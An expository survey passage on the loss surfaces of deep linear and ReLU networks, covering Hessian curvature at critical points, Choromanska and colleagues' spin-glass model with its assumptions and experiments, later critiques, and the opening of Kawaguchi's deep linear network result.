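# Local minima and Hessians of deep linear and ReLU networks: the results of Choromanska, Kawaguchi and their successors

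## Minima, saddle points and what the Hessian shows

A neural network computes an output from an input using a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to every entry of the result. A common choice is the ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the targets on a set of examples.

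During training the data stay fixed and the weights move. So theorists treat the error as a function of the weights alone. Collect all the weights into one long vector $W$, and let $f(x_i,W)$ be the output on training input $x_i$, whose target is $y_i$. The squared loss is

$$L(W)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f(x_i,W)-y_i\|^2 .$$

(Some papers divide by $N$, which doesn't change where the minima are.) The graph of $L$ is the loss surface. Gradient descent starts somewhere on it, usually at random, and takes small steps in the direction where $L$ falls fastest. It uses only local information, so it can in principle stop at a point that is lower than its surroundings but far above the lowest possible loss. This raises the questions of whether the local minima of $L$ are all as good as the best one, and whether the surface around them rises in every direction, like a bowl, or stays level in some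 directions, like a valley with a flat floor.

Training even a small neural network is computationally hard in the worst case. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (conference paper 1988, journal version 1992), Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three on/off threshold units can fit a given training set exactly, which means that no known algorithm does this efficiently in all cases. For ReLUs, *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) separately proves that minimizing the squared error is NP-hard even for a single unit, and *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) shows that two-layer networks remain hard to train when the inputs have only two coordinates. According to Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016), such concerns once led many researchers to turn from neural networks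 to methods with convex losses. Yet gradient descent routinely trains large networks to low loss. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns the hardest possible training sets, but it still needs explaining. One possible explanation is that the loss surfaces that arise in practice have no poor local minima, as Baldi and Hornik conjectured in 1989 for networks without activation functions.

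### Critical points and curvature

A local minimum is a setting of the weights such that no other setting in some neighbourhood has lower loss. It is a global minimum if no setting anywhere has lower loss. Otherwise it is a poor local minimum, also called "bad", "spurious" or "suboptimal" in the literature. The definition allows ties, so every interior point of a plateau counts as a local minimum.

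Where $L$ is smooth, its gradient must be zero at a local minimum, because otherwise a small step against the gradient would lower the loss. Points with zero gradient are called critical points. Those that are neither local minima nor local maxima are saddle points, from which the loss rises along some paths and falls along others.

The second derivatives help to tell these apart. The Hessian $H$ is the square matrix with entries $H_{ij}=\partial^2L/\partial W_i\,\partial W_j$. At a critical point $W$ the first-order term of the Taylor expansion vanishes, so for a small step $u$

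$$L(W+u)\approx L(W)+\tfrac12\,u^{\top}Hu .$$

Because $H$ is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the surface along its eigenvector. The index of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues of $H$ there.

If all eigenvalues of $H$ are positive and the smallest is $\mu$, then $H$ is positive definite and the quadratic term is at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\|u\|^2$. The error in the approximation shrinks like $\|u\|^3$, so for small enough steps the quadratic term exceeds the error and the loss rises in every direction. The point is therefore a local minimum. It is also isolated, meaning that no other critical point is close by, because the gradient at $W+u$ is approximately $Hu$ for small $u$, and $Hu$ is nonzero whenever $u$ is. Such a minimum is called non-degenerate.

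If the Hessian at a critical point has a negative eigenvalue, the loss decreases along the corresponding eigenvector, so the point is not a local minimum. Such a saddle point is called a strict saddle.

The remaining case is a Hessian that is positive semidefinite but not positive definite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues but at least one zero eigenvalue. The corresponding eigenvector is a flat direction, and the Hessian alone can't determine whether the point is a minimum or a saddle. For example, $x^2+y^4$, $x^2-y^4$ and $x^2$ (as a function of both $x$ and $y$) all have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The first has an isolated minimum there, the second has a saddle, and the third has a whole line of minima through the origin. A saddle like the second, whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, is a degenerate saddle. A positive semidefinite Hessian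 is thus necessary for a smooth minimum and a positive definite one is sufficient. Much of the theory of loss surfaces concerns points that meet the first condition but not the second.

### The smallest network with two layers

Take one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no activation function. The network multiplies its input by a weight $w$ and then by a weight $v$. Give it a single training example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is

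$$L(v,w)=\tfrac12(1-vw)^2 .$$

*On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) uses this case as its introductory example. The partial derivatives are $-(1-vw)w$ with respect to $v$ and $-(1-vw)v$ with respect to $w$. The critical points, where both vanish, are the hyperbola $vw=1$, where the loss is zero, and the origin, where it is $\frac12$.

Differentiating once more gives

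$$H(v,w)=\begin{pmatrix} w^2 & 2vw-1\\ 2vw-1 & v^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the origin, the Hessian's diagonal entries are 0 and its off-diagonal entries are $-1$, so its eigenvalues are $+1$, along $(1,-1)$, and $-1$, along $(1,1)$. The origin is a strict saddle because increasing both weights by a small $\epsilon$ lowers the loss to $\frac12(1-\epsilon^2)^2$, while increasing one and decreasing the other by $\epsilon$ raises it to $\frac12(1+\epsilon^2)^2$. $L$ is also not convex, because the origin lies halfway between the global minima $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and has a higher loss than either.

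On the hyperbola the off-diagonal entries are 1. The determinant is $v^2w^2-1=0$ and the trace is $v^2+w^2$, so the eigenvalues are $0$ and $v^2+w^2$. The flat direction is $(v,-w)$, tangent to the hyperbola. Along the hyperbola, one weight grows while the other shrinks, and their product stays at 1. Every local minimum here is global, and none is isolated.

The second eigenvalue varies along this valley floor. It is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$, although the network computes the same function at both points. Lejay and colleagues note that $v^2-w^2$ stays constant under gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The starting point therefore determines where training ends. The path runs into the saddle only if it starts on the line $v=-w$.

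The example is overparameterized, meaning it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data exactly. It has two weights, and one would be enough.

### Morse functions and weight decay

A smooth function is a Morse function if all its critical points are non-degenerate, meaning that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalue at any of them. Near each critical point, one can choose coordinates in which the function is a constant plus or minus the square of each coordinate, with as many minus signs as the index. Morse functions are typical in the sense that there is one arbitrarily close to any bounded smooth function. The two-weight loss is not a Morse function, and *How Regularization Affects the Geometry of Loss Functions* (Bottman, Cooper and Lerario, 2023) reports that the unregularized loss of a deep nonlinear network typically isn't either. Symmetry is a common source of flat directions.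 In the two-weight loss, multiplying $v$ by a nonzero constant and dividing $w$ by it leaves the loss unchanged.

Practitioners often train on a modified loss with a penalty on large weights. The standard form is weight decay, also called L2 regularization:

$$L_\lambda(W)=L(W)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2,\qquad \lambda>0 ,$$

where $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian, so at any given $W$ every eigenvalue goes up by exactly $\lambda$. This looks like an instant cure for flat directions, and it would be one if the minima stayed where they were. But the penalty also changes the gradient, and so the critical points move. At the new ones the Hessian of the original loss may have negative eigenvalues, which can cancel the added $\lambda$.

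### ReLU networks: one smooth piece per activation pattern

The function $\max(0,x)$ has a kink at zero, so the loss of a ReLU network does not have a Hessian everywhere. It does have one at almost every setting of the weights. Milne (2018), in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, makes the structure visible by writing the output for an input $a$ as a product of matrices,

$$y(a,W)=S_{H+1}W_H^{\top}S_H W_{H-1}^{\top}\cdots S_1W_0^{\top}a ,$$

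where $W_0,\dots,W_H$ are the weight matrices and each "switch" $S_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The record of all switches for all training inputs is the activation pattern. A small change of the weights leaves the pattern alone unless the input to some unit crosses zero. As long as the pattern holds, the network treats each example as a deep linear network would, a deep linear network being one without activation functions, whose output is simply a product of weight matrices applied to the input. That output is a polynomial in the weights, and the squared loss is one as well.

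Weight space is therefore divided into regions, one for each pattern that can occur. With $N$ examples and $D$ units, there are at most $2^{ND}$ regions. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, show that the regions are open and that the boundaries between them have zero volume. They use the hinge loss, a classification loss. *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2020) gives the corresponding partition for networks of any depth under convex losses, including the squared loss. If every activation is linear, there is only one region.

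Putting a ReLU on the hidden unit of the two-weight network gives the loss $\frac12(1-v\max(0,w))^2$. For $w>0$ the unit is on and the loss is the same $\frac12(1-vw)^2$ as before, with one branch of the hyperbola as its minima. For $w<0$ the unit is off, so the output is 0 for any $v$ and the loss is always $\frac12$. Because the loss is constant on this half-plane, the gradient and Hessian are both zero there, every point is a poor local minimum, and gradient descent that starts there never moves.

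A minimum can also lie on a boundary between pieces. Take the network $\max(0,wx)$ with a single weight $w$, inputs $1$ and $-1$, and the target $-1$ for both. The loss is $\frac12(1+|w|)^2+\frac12$. Its minimum is at $w=0$, where the surface has a sharp crease and no second derivative. Although boundaries have zero volume, Laurent and von Brecht prove that under the hinge loss every local minimum lies either on a boundary or in a region where the loss is constant. The squared loss adds upward curvature, so it also allows ordinary bowl-shaped minima inside a piece. A theorem about the Hessian of a ReLU network therefore applies only inside the pieces, and the boundaries need a separate argument.

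### Quality and shape are separate

The loss at a minimum and the curvature around it are separate properties. The points on the hyperbola $vw=1$ are degenerate global minima. The minima on the plateau where the ReLU is switched off are also degenerate, but they are poor. The single-weight loss $\frac12(1-w)^2$ has a nondegenerate global minimum, where the second derivative is 1.

For a minimum that is poor and non-degenerate, one weight and two examples suffice. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, plot the error of a single unit with the S-shaped activation $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$:

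$$E(w)=(0.55-\sigma(10w))^2+(0.25-\sigma(0.7w))^2 .$$

The first term vanishes at $w\approx0.02$ and the second at $w\approx-1.57$, so no weight fits both examples. $E$ has a minimum near the first value, with error about 0.064 and second derivative about 12.5, and another near the second, with error about 0.30 and second derivative about 0.034. Near the second minimum, $\sigma(10w)$ is so close to zero that the first term is nearly constant at $0.55^2$ and its gradient is negligible. Both minima are isolated, and the flatter one has the higher error. Auer and colleagues also construct training sets of $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions with $\lfloor n/d\rfloor^d$ distinct local minima, though all of these sets rely on targets that the unit cannot fit. They prove that a single unit with a monotone activation has no poor minima when it can fit the targets.

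Larger networks can have local minima that are not global. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained a network with six hidden ReLU units and output weights fixed at one. The targets came from another network of the same form, so zero loss was attainable. They averaged the loss over normally distributed inputs instead of a finite training set, which smooths out the kinks so that the Hessian is defined at the points in question. Gradient descent found a point where the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue is at least 0.0046, so the loss curves upward in every direction. A computer-assisted proof shows that a local minimum with loss of at least 0.025 lies within about $10^{-7}$ of that point.

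Even the full Hessian spectrum may not distinguish global minima from poor local minima. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, computed the spectrum for the same kind of problem with $d$ inputs and $d$ hidden units. Most eigenvalues cluster near small positive constants, while a number proportional to $d$ grow linearly with $d$. The spectra at the global minima and at the poor local minima they studied agree up to terms of order $d^{-1/2}$.

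In some settings, the shape of a local minimum does determine its quality. For fully connected networks with the hinge loss and leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of a negative input, Laurent and von Brecht prove that on all but exceptional data the flat local minima have zero loss and the sharp ones have positive loss. The result needs the leak because ordinary ReLUs output zero for negative inputs, so a training example can activate no hidden units, and a flat minimum can then be poor.

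## Choromanska and co-authors: poor minima become rare in large networks

Poor minima are easy to construct in small networks, but researchers repeatedly found that training larger ones from different random starting points gave nearly the same performance. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) offered a statistical explanation, without trying to rule out poor minima. They treated the loss as a random function of very many variables and used results from the theory of disordered magnets to count the critical points at each value of the loss.

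The idea that poor minima are rare in high dimensions predates the work of Choromanska and colleagues. If each of the $n$ curvatures at a critical point were independently positive or negative with equal probability, only one critical point in $2^n$ would be a minimum. For random Gaussian functions, the probabilities depend on the function's value at the critical point. Curvatures are mostly positive at low critical points, but many are negative at high ones, so high critical points are almost always saddles and the minima lie near the bottom. Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) found experimentally that the loss surfaces of neural networks follow the same pattern. They did not explain why a network's loss should resemble a random Gaussian function, which Choromanska and colleagues set out to do.

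### The output as a sum over paths

The derivation starts from an exact identity. Take a fully connected ReLU network with one output and $H$ layers of weights. (From here on $H$ is the depth, not the Hessian.) A path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output, so it uses exactly $H$ weights. Since each ReLU is either on or off, the output is a sum with one term per path:

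$$Y=q\sum_{p=1}^{\Psi}X_p\,A_p\prod_{k=1}^{H}w_p^{(k)} .$$

Here $\Psi$ is the number of paths, $X_p$ is the input where path $p$ starts, $A_p$ is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is a normalizing constant.

With inputs $x_1,x_2$, hidden units $a,b$ and one output there are four paths. Leaving out $q$ and the ReLU on the output unit,

$$Y=A_a v_a(w_{1a}x_1+w_{2a}x_2)+A_b v_b(w_{1b}x_1+w_{2b}x_2).$$

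Each input appears in two of the four products, and both paths through $a$ share the switch $A_a$. The switch also depends on the inputs and the weights, since $A_a=1$ exactly when $w_{1a}x_1+w_{2a}x_2>0$. The next steps discard all of these dependencies.

### From the path sum to a spin glass

Choromanska and colleagues first assume that each $X_p$ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, so the two copies of $x_1$ in the example become two unrelated numbers. They admit that real networks are full of the dependencies this assumption ignores, but they argue that no theory existed for the dependent case and that experiments show similar behaviour anyway.

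Next, each $A_p$ becomes a coin flip that comes up 1 with the same probability $\rho$ on every path, independently of the inputs. Averaging over the flips gives

$$\mathbb{E}_A[Y]=q\,\rho\sum_{p=1}^{\Psi}X_p\prod_{k=1}^{H}w_p^{(k)} .$$

The ReLUs now survive only as the constant factor $\rho$.

The architecture still dictates which weights occur together on a path. To remove this pattern, the authors assume that many of the weights are redundant. They cite experiments in which up to 95% of a network's weights could be predicted from the others, or left untrained, with almost no loss of accuracy. They therefore replace the network with one that has the same connections but only $s$ distinct weights. If the two networks classify at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples differently, the correlation between their predicted classes is at least $(1-2\epsilon)/(1+2\epsilon)$, or 0.82 for $\epsilon=0.05$.

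A further assumption, uniformity, spreads the $s$ distinct weights evenly over the connections, so that every ordered product of $H$ of them occurs about equally often. If the frequencies stay within a factor $c$ of perfect evenness, the correlation with the perfectly even version is at least $1/c^2$. Choromanska and co-authors then set $s=\Lambda=\Psi^{1/H}$, which gives $\Lambda^H=\Psi$ ordered products, one for each path. Finally, they fix the sum of the squared weights, which confines the weights to a sphere.

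That leaves the loss function. For the absolute loss $|Y_t-Y|$, the authors set the target $Y_t$ to $S$ or $-S$, where $S$ is the largest output the simplified network can reach. The difference then never changes sign, and the loss is simply $S-Y$ or $S+Y$. For the hinge loss $\max(0,1-Y_tY)$, they replace the maximum with another independent coin flip, which again leaves a linear function of $Y$. Because the $X$'s are symmetric about zero, the sign in front of $Y$ makes no statistical difference. Up to constants, both losses become

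$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda}X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H},\qquad \frac1\Lambda\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda}w_i^2=1 .$$

Physicists call this the Hamiltonian, or energy function, of the $H$-spin spherical spin glass. A spin glass is a magnet whose spins interact with random strengths and so have no simple common alignment. The weights correspond to the spins, the data to the interaction strengths, and the depth to the number of spins in each interaction. At any fixed $w$, $\mathcal{L}(w)$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\Lambda$. The values of $\mathcal{L}$ at two weight vectors separated by an angle $\theta$ have correlation $(\cos\theta)^H$, which is only $1/8$ for $H=3$ and an angle of 60 degrees.

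The reduction in size is drastic. A network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output has 2,001,000 weights and $10^9$ paths, so $\Lambda=1000$. The model keeps one weight in about 2,000, which goes far beyond the 95% redundancy in the cited experiments. The small network with inputs $x_1,x_2$ has six weights and four paths, so $\Lambda=2$. Its loss becomes, apart from a constant factor,

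$$X_{11}w_1^2+(X_{12}+X_{21})w_1w_2+X_{22}w_2^2\quad\text{on the circle } w_1^2+w_2^2=2 .$$

### The seven assumptions

Three of the authors soon asked other theorists to help make the link less artificial. Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), asked whether one could drop some of the assumptions and still connect networks to spin glasses. They labelled seven assumptions, and the letter "u" marks the two that they considered unrealistic. Matched to the steps of the derivation, with the help of Kawaguchi's account of the labels, they are:

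| Label | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A1p | Every path is active with the same probability $\rho$ |
| A2p | The inputs are normally distributed |
| A3p, A4p | Redundancy and uniformity: few distinct weights, evenly spread |
| A5u | Whether a path is active doesn't depend on the inputs or the weights |
| A6u | Different paths have independent inputs |
| A7p | The weights lie on a sphere |

A6u is unrealistic because every input feeds many paths. A5u is unrealistic because the input largely determines which units are on, which is the purpose of a nonlinear activation.

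### Counting critical points

In *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010) had already calculated this Hamiltonian's average number of critical points. They used the Kac–Rice formula, a standard tool for counting the zeros of a random gradient. The formula multiplies the probability density of a zero gradient at each point by the expected absolute value of the Hessian's determinant there, then integrates the product over the sphere. The Hamiltonian is statistically the same at every point of the sphere, so the product only has to be calculated at one point. At that point, given the Hamiltonian's value, the Hessian is a random symmetric matrix plus a multiple of the identity.

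Write $u=\mathcal{L}/\Lambda$ for the loss per weight. For fixed $k$, the mean number of critical points of index $k$ below height $u$ grows like $e^{\Lambda\Theta_k(u)}$. The threshold is

$$E_\infty=2\sqrt{\frac{H-1}{H}} ,$$

and for $u\le -E_\infty$ the growth rate is

$$\Theta_k(u)=\tfrac12\log(H-1)-\frac{H-2}{4(H-1)}u^2-(k+1)\,I(u),\qquad I(u)=\frac{2}{E_\infty^2}\int_u^{-E_\infty}\!\!\sqrt{z^2-E_\infty^2}\,dz .$$

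Above $-E_\infty$, $\Theta_k$ is constant, because going higher adds no further critical points of index $k$.

For $H\ge3$, $\Theta_k$ crosses zero at a height $-E_k$. As $\Lambda$ grows, the mean number of critical points of index $k$ shrinks exponentially below that height and grows exponentially above it. Since $I$ is positive below the threshold $-E_\infty$, the growth rate there decreases with $k$, so $E_0>E_1>E_2>\dots$, and the $E_k$ converge to $E_\infty$.

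The global minimum, which physicists call the ground state, is close to $-\Lambda E_0$. Auffinger and colleagues proved that, asymptotically, it is no lower than this value for any $H\ge3$ and equals it for even $H\ge4$. Kivimae and McKenna (2026), in *A Universal Lower Bound for the Complexity of Gaussian-Divisible Spin Glasses*, cite later work that proves equality for odd $H$.

Between $-\Lambda E_0$ and $-\Lambda E_1$, virtually every critical point is a local minimum. The next band, up to $-\Lambda E_2$, also contains saddles of index 1, the band after that adds saddles of index 2, and the pattern continues up to $-\Lambda E_\infty$. Above that threshold only saddles remain, and their index grows with $\Lambda$. The probability of finding a local minimum clearly above the threshold is at most of order $e^{-c\Lambda^2}$ for some positive $c$. This is much smaller than the $2^{-\Lambda}$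 of the coin-toss picture, because the eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent.

### Three layers and a thousand weights

For $H=3$ the threshold is $E_\infty=2\sqrt{2/3}\approx1.633$. Solving $\Theta_k(-E_k)=0$ numerically gives $E_0\approx1.657$, $E_1\approx1.653$ and $E_2\approx1.650$. With $\Lambda=1000$, the global minimum is therefore near $-1657$, index-1 saddles begin near $-1653$, and no local minima occur much above $-1633$.

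A random starting point has a loss of about zero, give or take 32. Even the highest local minimum has therefore covered 98.5% of the distance to the global one. In this sense the model has no seriously poor minima, though it has very many minima that are not global. To leading exponential order there are $e^{13.2}$ local minima, roughly half a million, among $e^{346.6}\approx10^{150}$ critical points. (The formula omits factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, and at this size they can still change the first number a good deal.)

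The band widens as networks get deeper, however, because $E_\infty$ never exceeds 2 while $E_0$ keeps growing. For ten layers, the same equations give $E_\infty\approx1.90$ and $E_0\approx2.14$, so the highest minima in the band fall 11% short of the global minimum. For a hundred layers, the values are 1.99 and 2.73, and the gap is 27%. Adding weights makes minima above the band rarer but doesn't narrow the band, because its limits, divided by the number of weights, depend only on $H$.

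From this picture, Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of the data) gets past the high saddles and becomes stuck near the top of the band, around $-\Lambda E_\infty$. To reach the global minimum from there, it would have to climb over barriers whose height grows in proportion to $\Lambda$, which they argue takes exponentially long.

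The counts do not fully establish this conclusion, for two reasons. First, the formulas give only the mean number of critical points. A tiny mean is enough to show that a region has no critical points with high probability, but a huge mean can come from a few atypical surfaces, so it does not guarantee that a typical surface has many. Auffinger and colleagues stated that they could not prove the required concentration of the counts around their means, a problem that *Concentration of the complexity of spherical pure $p$-spin models at arbitrary energies* (2021) takes up. Second, the number of minima at each height does not determine which of them gradient descent reaches, since some may attract far more starting points than others.

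### Why the model's minima are non-degenerate

The threshold has a simple explanation in terms of the Hessian. At a critical point of height $\Lambda u$, the Hessian along the sphere behaves like

$$\sqrt{H(H-1)}\;G\;-\;Hu\,I ,$$

where $I$ is now the identity matrix and $G$ is a random symmetric matrix with normal entries. For large $\Lambda$ the eigenvalues of $G$ fill the interval $[-2,2]$, and their histogram has the shape of a semicircle.

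The shift $-Hu$ comes from the spherical constraint. Every term of the polynomial $\mathcal{L}$ has degree $H$, so shrinking all the weights moves the loss toward zero, which raises it at a low point, where $u$ is negative. The sphere curves inward from its tangent plane, so each step along it also moves slightly inward, and this raises the loss a little. The effect adds $H|u|$ to every eigenvalue, much as weight decay adds $\lambda$.

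The eigenvalues thus fill the interval from $H|u|-2\sqrt{H(H-1)}$ to $H|u|+2\sqrt{H(H-1)}$. The lower end is positive exactly when $|u|>E_\infty$. For $H=3$ and $u=-1$, the interval runs from $-1.9$ to $7.9$, and about 14% of the eigenvalues are negative. With $\Lambda=1000$, such a critical point has about 136 downhill directions. At the threshold the interval is $[0,\,9.8]$, and at the ground state it is about $[0.07,\,9.87]$. A saddle of index $k$ below the threshold needs $k$ eigenvalues to fall outside the semicircle and below zero. Each of these eigenvalues reduces the probability by another factor of $e^{-\Lambda I(u)}$, which produces the layers.

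Minima strictly below the threshold therefore have a positive definite Hessian, with a gap between zero and the smallest eigenvalue. The Hamiltonian is a Morse function with probability one.

Real networks differ from the model. In their introduction, Choromanska and colleagues describe the minima of large networks as "highly degenerate, with many eigenvalues of the Hessian near zero", but the model has few such eigenvalues. Even at the threshold, only about 0.2% of its eigenvalues are smaller than a hundredth of the largest. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021) note the same conflict in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*. They cite measurements of deep networks whose Hessians have several very large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero, which is far from a semicircle.

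The two-weight loss $\frac12(1-vw)^2$ shows how the spin-glass assumptions remove flat directions. The network has a single path, so $\Lambda=1$, and the spin-glass version keeps one weight with $w^2=1$. Two isolated points therefore replace the curve of minima $vw=1$. The redundancy assumption uses the same set of weights for every layer, so a change in one layer can no longer be offset by a change in another, and the spherical constraint prevents rescaling. As Kawaguchi notes, without the spherical constraint the number of local minima can be uncountable. The model's non-degenerate minima therefore follow from its assumptions and give no evidence about the Hessian of a real network.

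### The experiments

Choromanska and colleagues compared simulated spin glasses with trained networks. They ran stochastic gradient descent on spin glasses with values of $\Lambda$ from 25 to 500, starting from 1,000 random points on the sphere for each value. For the networks, they shrank the MNIST images of handwritten digits to $10\times10$ pixels. They then trained networks with a single hidden layer of 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 units, 1,000 of each size, for 200 passes through the data.

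In both the spin glasses and the networks, the final losses were closer together at larger sizes. Small spin glasses often ended in poor minima, while large ones concentrated near $-E_\infty$. For the networks, Choromanska and colleagues plotted test losses after dividing out a fitted curve for the average at each size, and the spread still shrank. The unscaled training losses in their supplement also narrowed, from a range of roughly 0.115 to 0.135 with 25 hidden units to a range of roughly 0.0615 to 0.0635 with 500.

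To check that training had ended near minima rather than high saddles, Choromanska and co-authors computed the Hessian's eigenvalues at the solutions for networks with 10, 25, 50 and 100 hidden units. The normalized index, the share of eigenvalues that are negative, was at most of the order of 0.01. That is low, but a network with 100 inputs and 25 hidden units has at least 2,500 weights, so an index of 0.01 would still mean 25 or more downhill directions. They also set every eigenvalue smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero. This is sensible for counting clear descent directions, but it leaves open whether the near-flat directions curve slightly up, slightly down or not at all.

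In another test they compared gradient descent with simulated annealing, a random search that uses no gradients and so is less likely to stall at saddles. Gradient descent did at least as well. To test redundancy, they also used annealing with each weight limited to three values, and accuracy fell by less than 2.5%.

The authors then asked whether a lower training loss was worth pursuing at all. The correlation between training loss and test loss across the 1,000 solutions fell steadily with size:

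| Hidden units | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Choromanska and co-authors concluded that searching for the global minimum of a large network is of little use and may lead to overfitting. Some of the decline in correlation between training and test loss may occur simply because the training losses are nearly equal, which leaves little variation for the test loss to correlate with.

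The experiments support the claim that large networks end at similar losses, but they are weaker evidence that the spin glass model explains why. A network with one hidden layer has $H=2$, a case in which the theory is trivial, as Auffinger and colleagues remark. The Hamiltonian is then a quadratic form, like the one on the circle above, and its critical points are the eigenvectors of a random matrix, each with both signs. The only local minima are the two eigenvectors for the lowest eigenvalue, and both are global. Taken literally, the model implies that networks of this depth have no poor minima at any size, whereas Choromanska and her co-authors interpret their results as showing that small networks do get stuck in them.

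### The targets and the nonlinearity disappear

Kawaguchi raised the most serious objection, which is that the final formula for $\mathcal{L}(w)$ contains neither the targets nor the activation function. The loss surface is therefore statistically the same whatever the network is supposed to learn.

The derivation treats the ReLUs as independent coin flips, which reduces them to a constant. It then makes the loss linear in the output, either by setting the absolute-loss targets to the edge of the reachable range or by replacing the hinge with a coin flip. The symmetry of the inputs then removes the target's sign. With a linear loss, adding up many training examples only produces new normal coefficients, so it no longer matters whether a single set of weights can fit all the examples. For the single units that Auer and colleagues studied, however, this determined whether poor minima could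 occur.

*The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), which builds on the same approach, introduces the simplifications as assumptions that "are made for the sake of analysis and do not hold". Choromanska and colleagues had themselves called them "possibly unrealistic". They defended the assumptions with simulations in which networks and spin glasses behaved alike, and they posed the open problem to invite others to close the gap between the simplified model and real networks.

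### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

One response was to make fewer assumptions and give up the spin glass model. Kawaguchi kept only parts of A1p and A5u and obtained a deep linear network instead. Milne gave a partial answer for ReLU networks with weight decay.

Baskerville and colleagues kept the spin-glass model and asked whether it depends on the ReLU. They reasoned that if the model's conclusions hold for real networks, those conclusions should hold for every activation function in practical use. They approximated a general activation function by one made of finitely many straight pieces and used independent random variables to select the piece. They also extended the heuristic argument to several outputs and to cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. They obtained the same Hamiltonian plus a non-random term that depends on the activation function.

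With the extra term, the Hessian is no longer just a shifted random matrix, so the original proof fails. Using a different method from random matrix theory, they recovered the same thresholds $E_0>E_1>\dots>E_\infty$ and the same exponential growth rates. Their bound on the index in the layer between $-E_k$ and $-E_{k+1}$ is slightly weaker, $k+2$ instead of $k$. The activation affects only the factors in front of the exponentials.

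Baskerville and colleagues conclude that this strengthens the case for the spin-glass link, because the link is not specific to the ReLU. But they also conclude that the theory is leaving out something important, because the choice of activation barely affects the theory and can make a large difference to training in practice.

They also tested the coin-flip assumption. If every unit were on with the same probability, each would be on for about the same share of the examples, and each example would switch on about the same share of the units. They measured both shares in fully connected and convolutional networks, before and after training, on MNIST digits and on random noise. For ReLU networks, the share of units that an example switches on was fairly constant, except when fully connected networks trained on digits received noise. The share of examples that switch on a given unit varied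 widely in most cases, but not in an untrained fully connected network on noise. The assumption is therefore least implausible before training and fails in trained networks, whose minima are the ones that matter. Even a constant share would not have established independence, since units can be on equally often and still switch together.

Baskerville and colleagues also cite evidence that the mean number of critical points may matter little for gradient methods, which never run for the exponentially long times over which such a landscape would matter. They say much of the newer work no longer derives spin glasses from networks but studies spin-glass-like functions directly, often with a planted signal to recover, as a manageable setting for gradient descent in high dimensions.

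Kivimae and McKenna relax the assumption that the distribution is normal. They study spin glasses, not networks, but their theorem bears on A2p. They allow interaction strengths of the form $\sqrt{t}\,G+\sqrt{1-t}\,B$, where $G$ is standard normal, $B$ is an independent variable with mean 0, variance 1 and tails that decay at least exponentially, and $t$ is any fixed number between 0 and 1. For $H\ge3$, the mean number of critical points still grows at least as fast as in the normal case. They know of no earlier rigorous result of this kind for any non-normal distribution.

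A lower bound shows that the critical points remain numerous, but it does not show that the minima stay in a narrow band near the bottom. Kivimae and McKenna report that Chen, Lu and Sen have simultaneously proved a matching upper bound under stricter conditions on the tails. Both results still require independent interaction strengths, which in a network is assumption A6u. Baskerville and colleagues' version of the spin-glass link also requires A6u, along with A5u, the other assumption singled out as unrealistic in the open problem.

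## Kawaguchi: deep linear networks have no poor local minima

A deep linear network discards only the activation function, whereas the spin-glass model also discards the training targets and the separate weights of each layer. A deep linear network computes a linear function however many layers it has, so a single matrix could compute the same function. Its loss is still non-convex, because the weights of different layers multiply one another. Deep linear networks therefore isolate the effect of depth on the loss surface. Kawaguchi proved that, under the squared loss, depth alone creates no poor local minima.

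### The 1989 result and its unfinished extension

Let the columns of $X$ be the $m$ training inputs, with $d_x$ numbers each, and let the columns of $Y$ be the targets, with $d_y$ numbers each. From here on $H$ is the number of hidden layers, so there are $H+1$ weight matrices. Their product is $R=W_{H+1}W_H\cdots W_1$, and the loss is

$$L(W)=\tfrac12\|RX-Y\|^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

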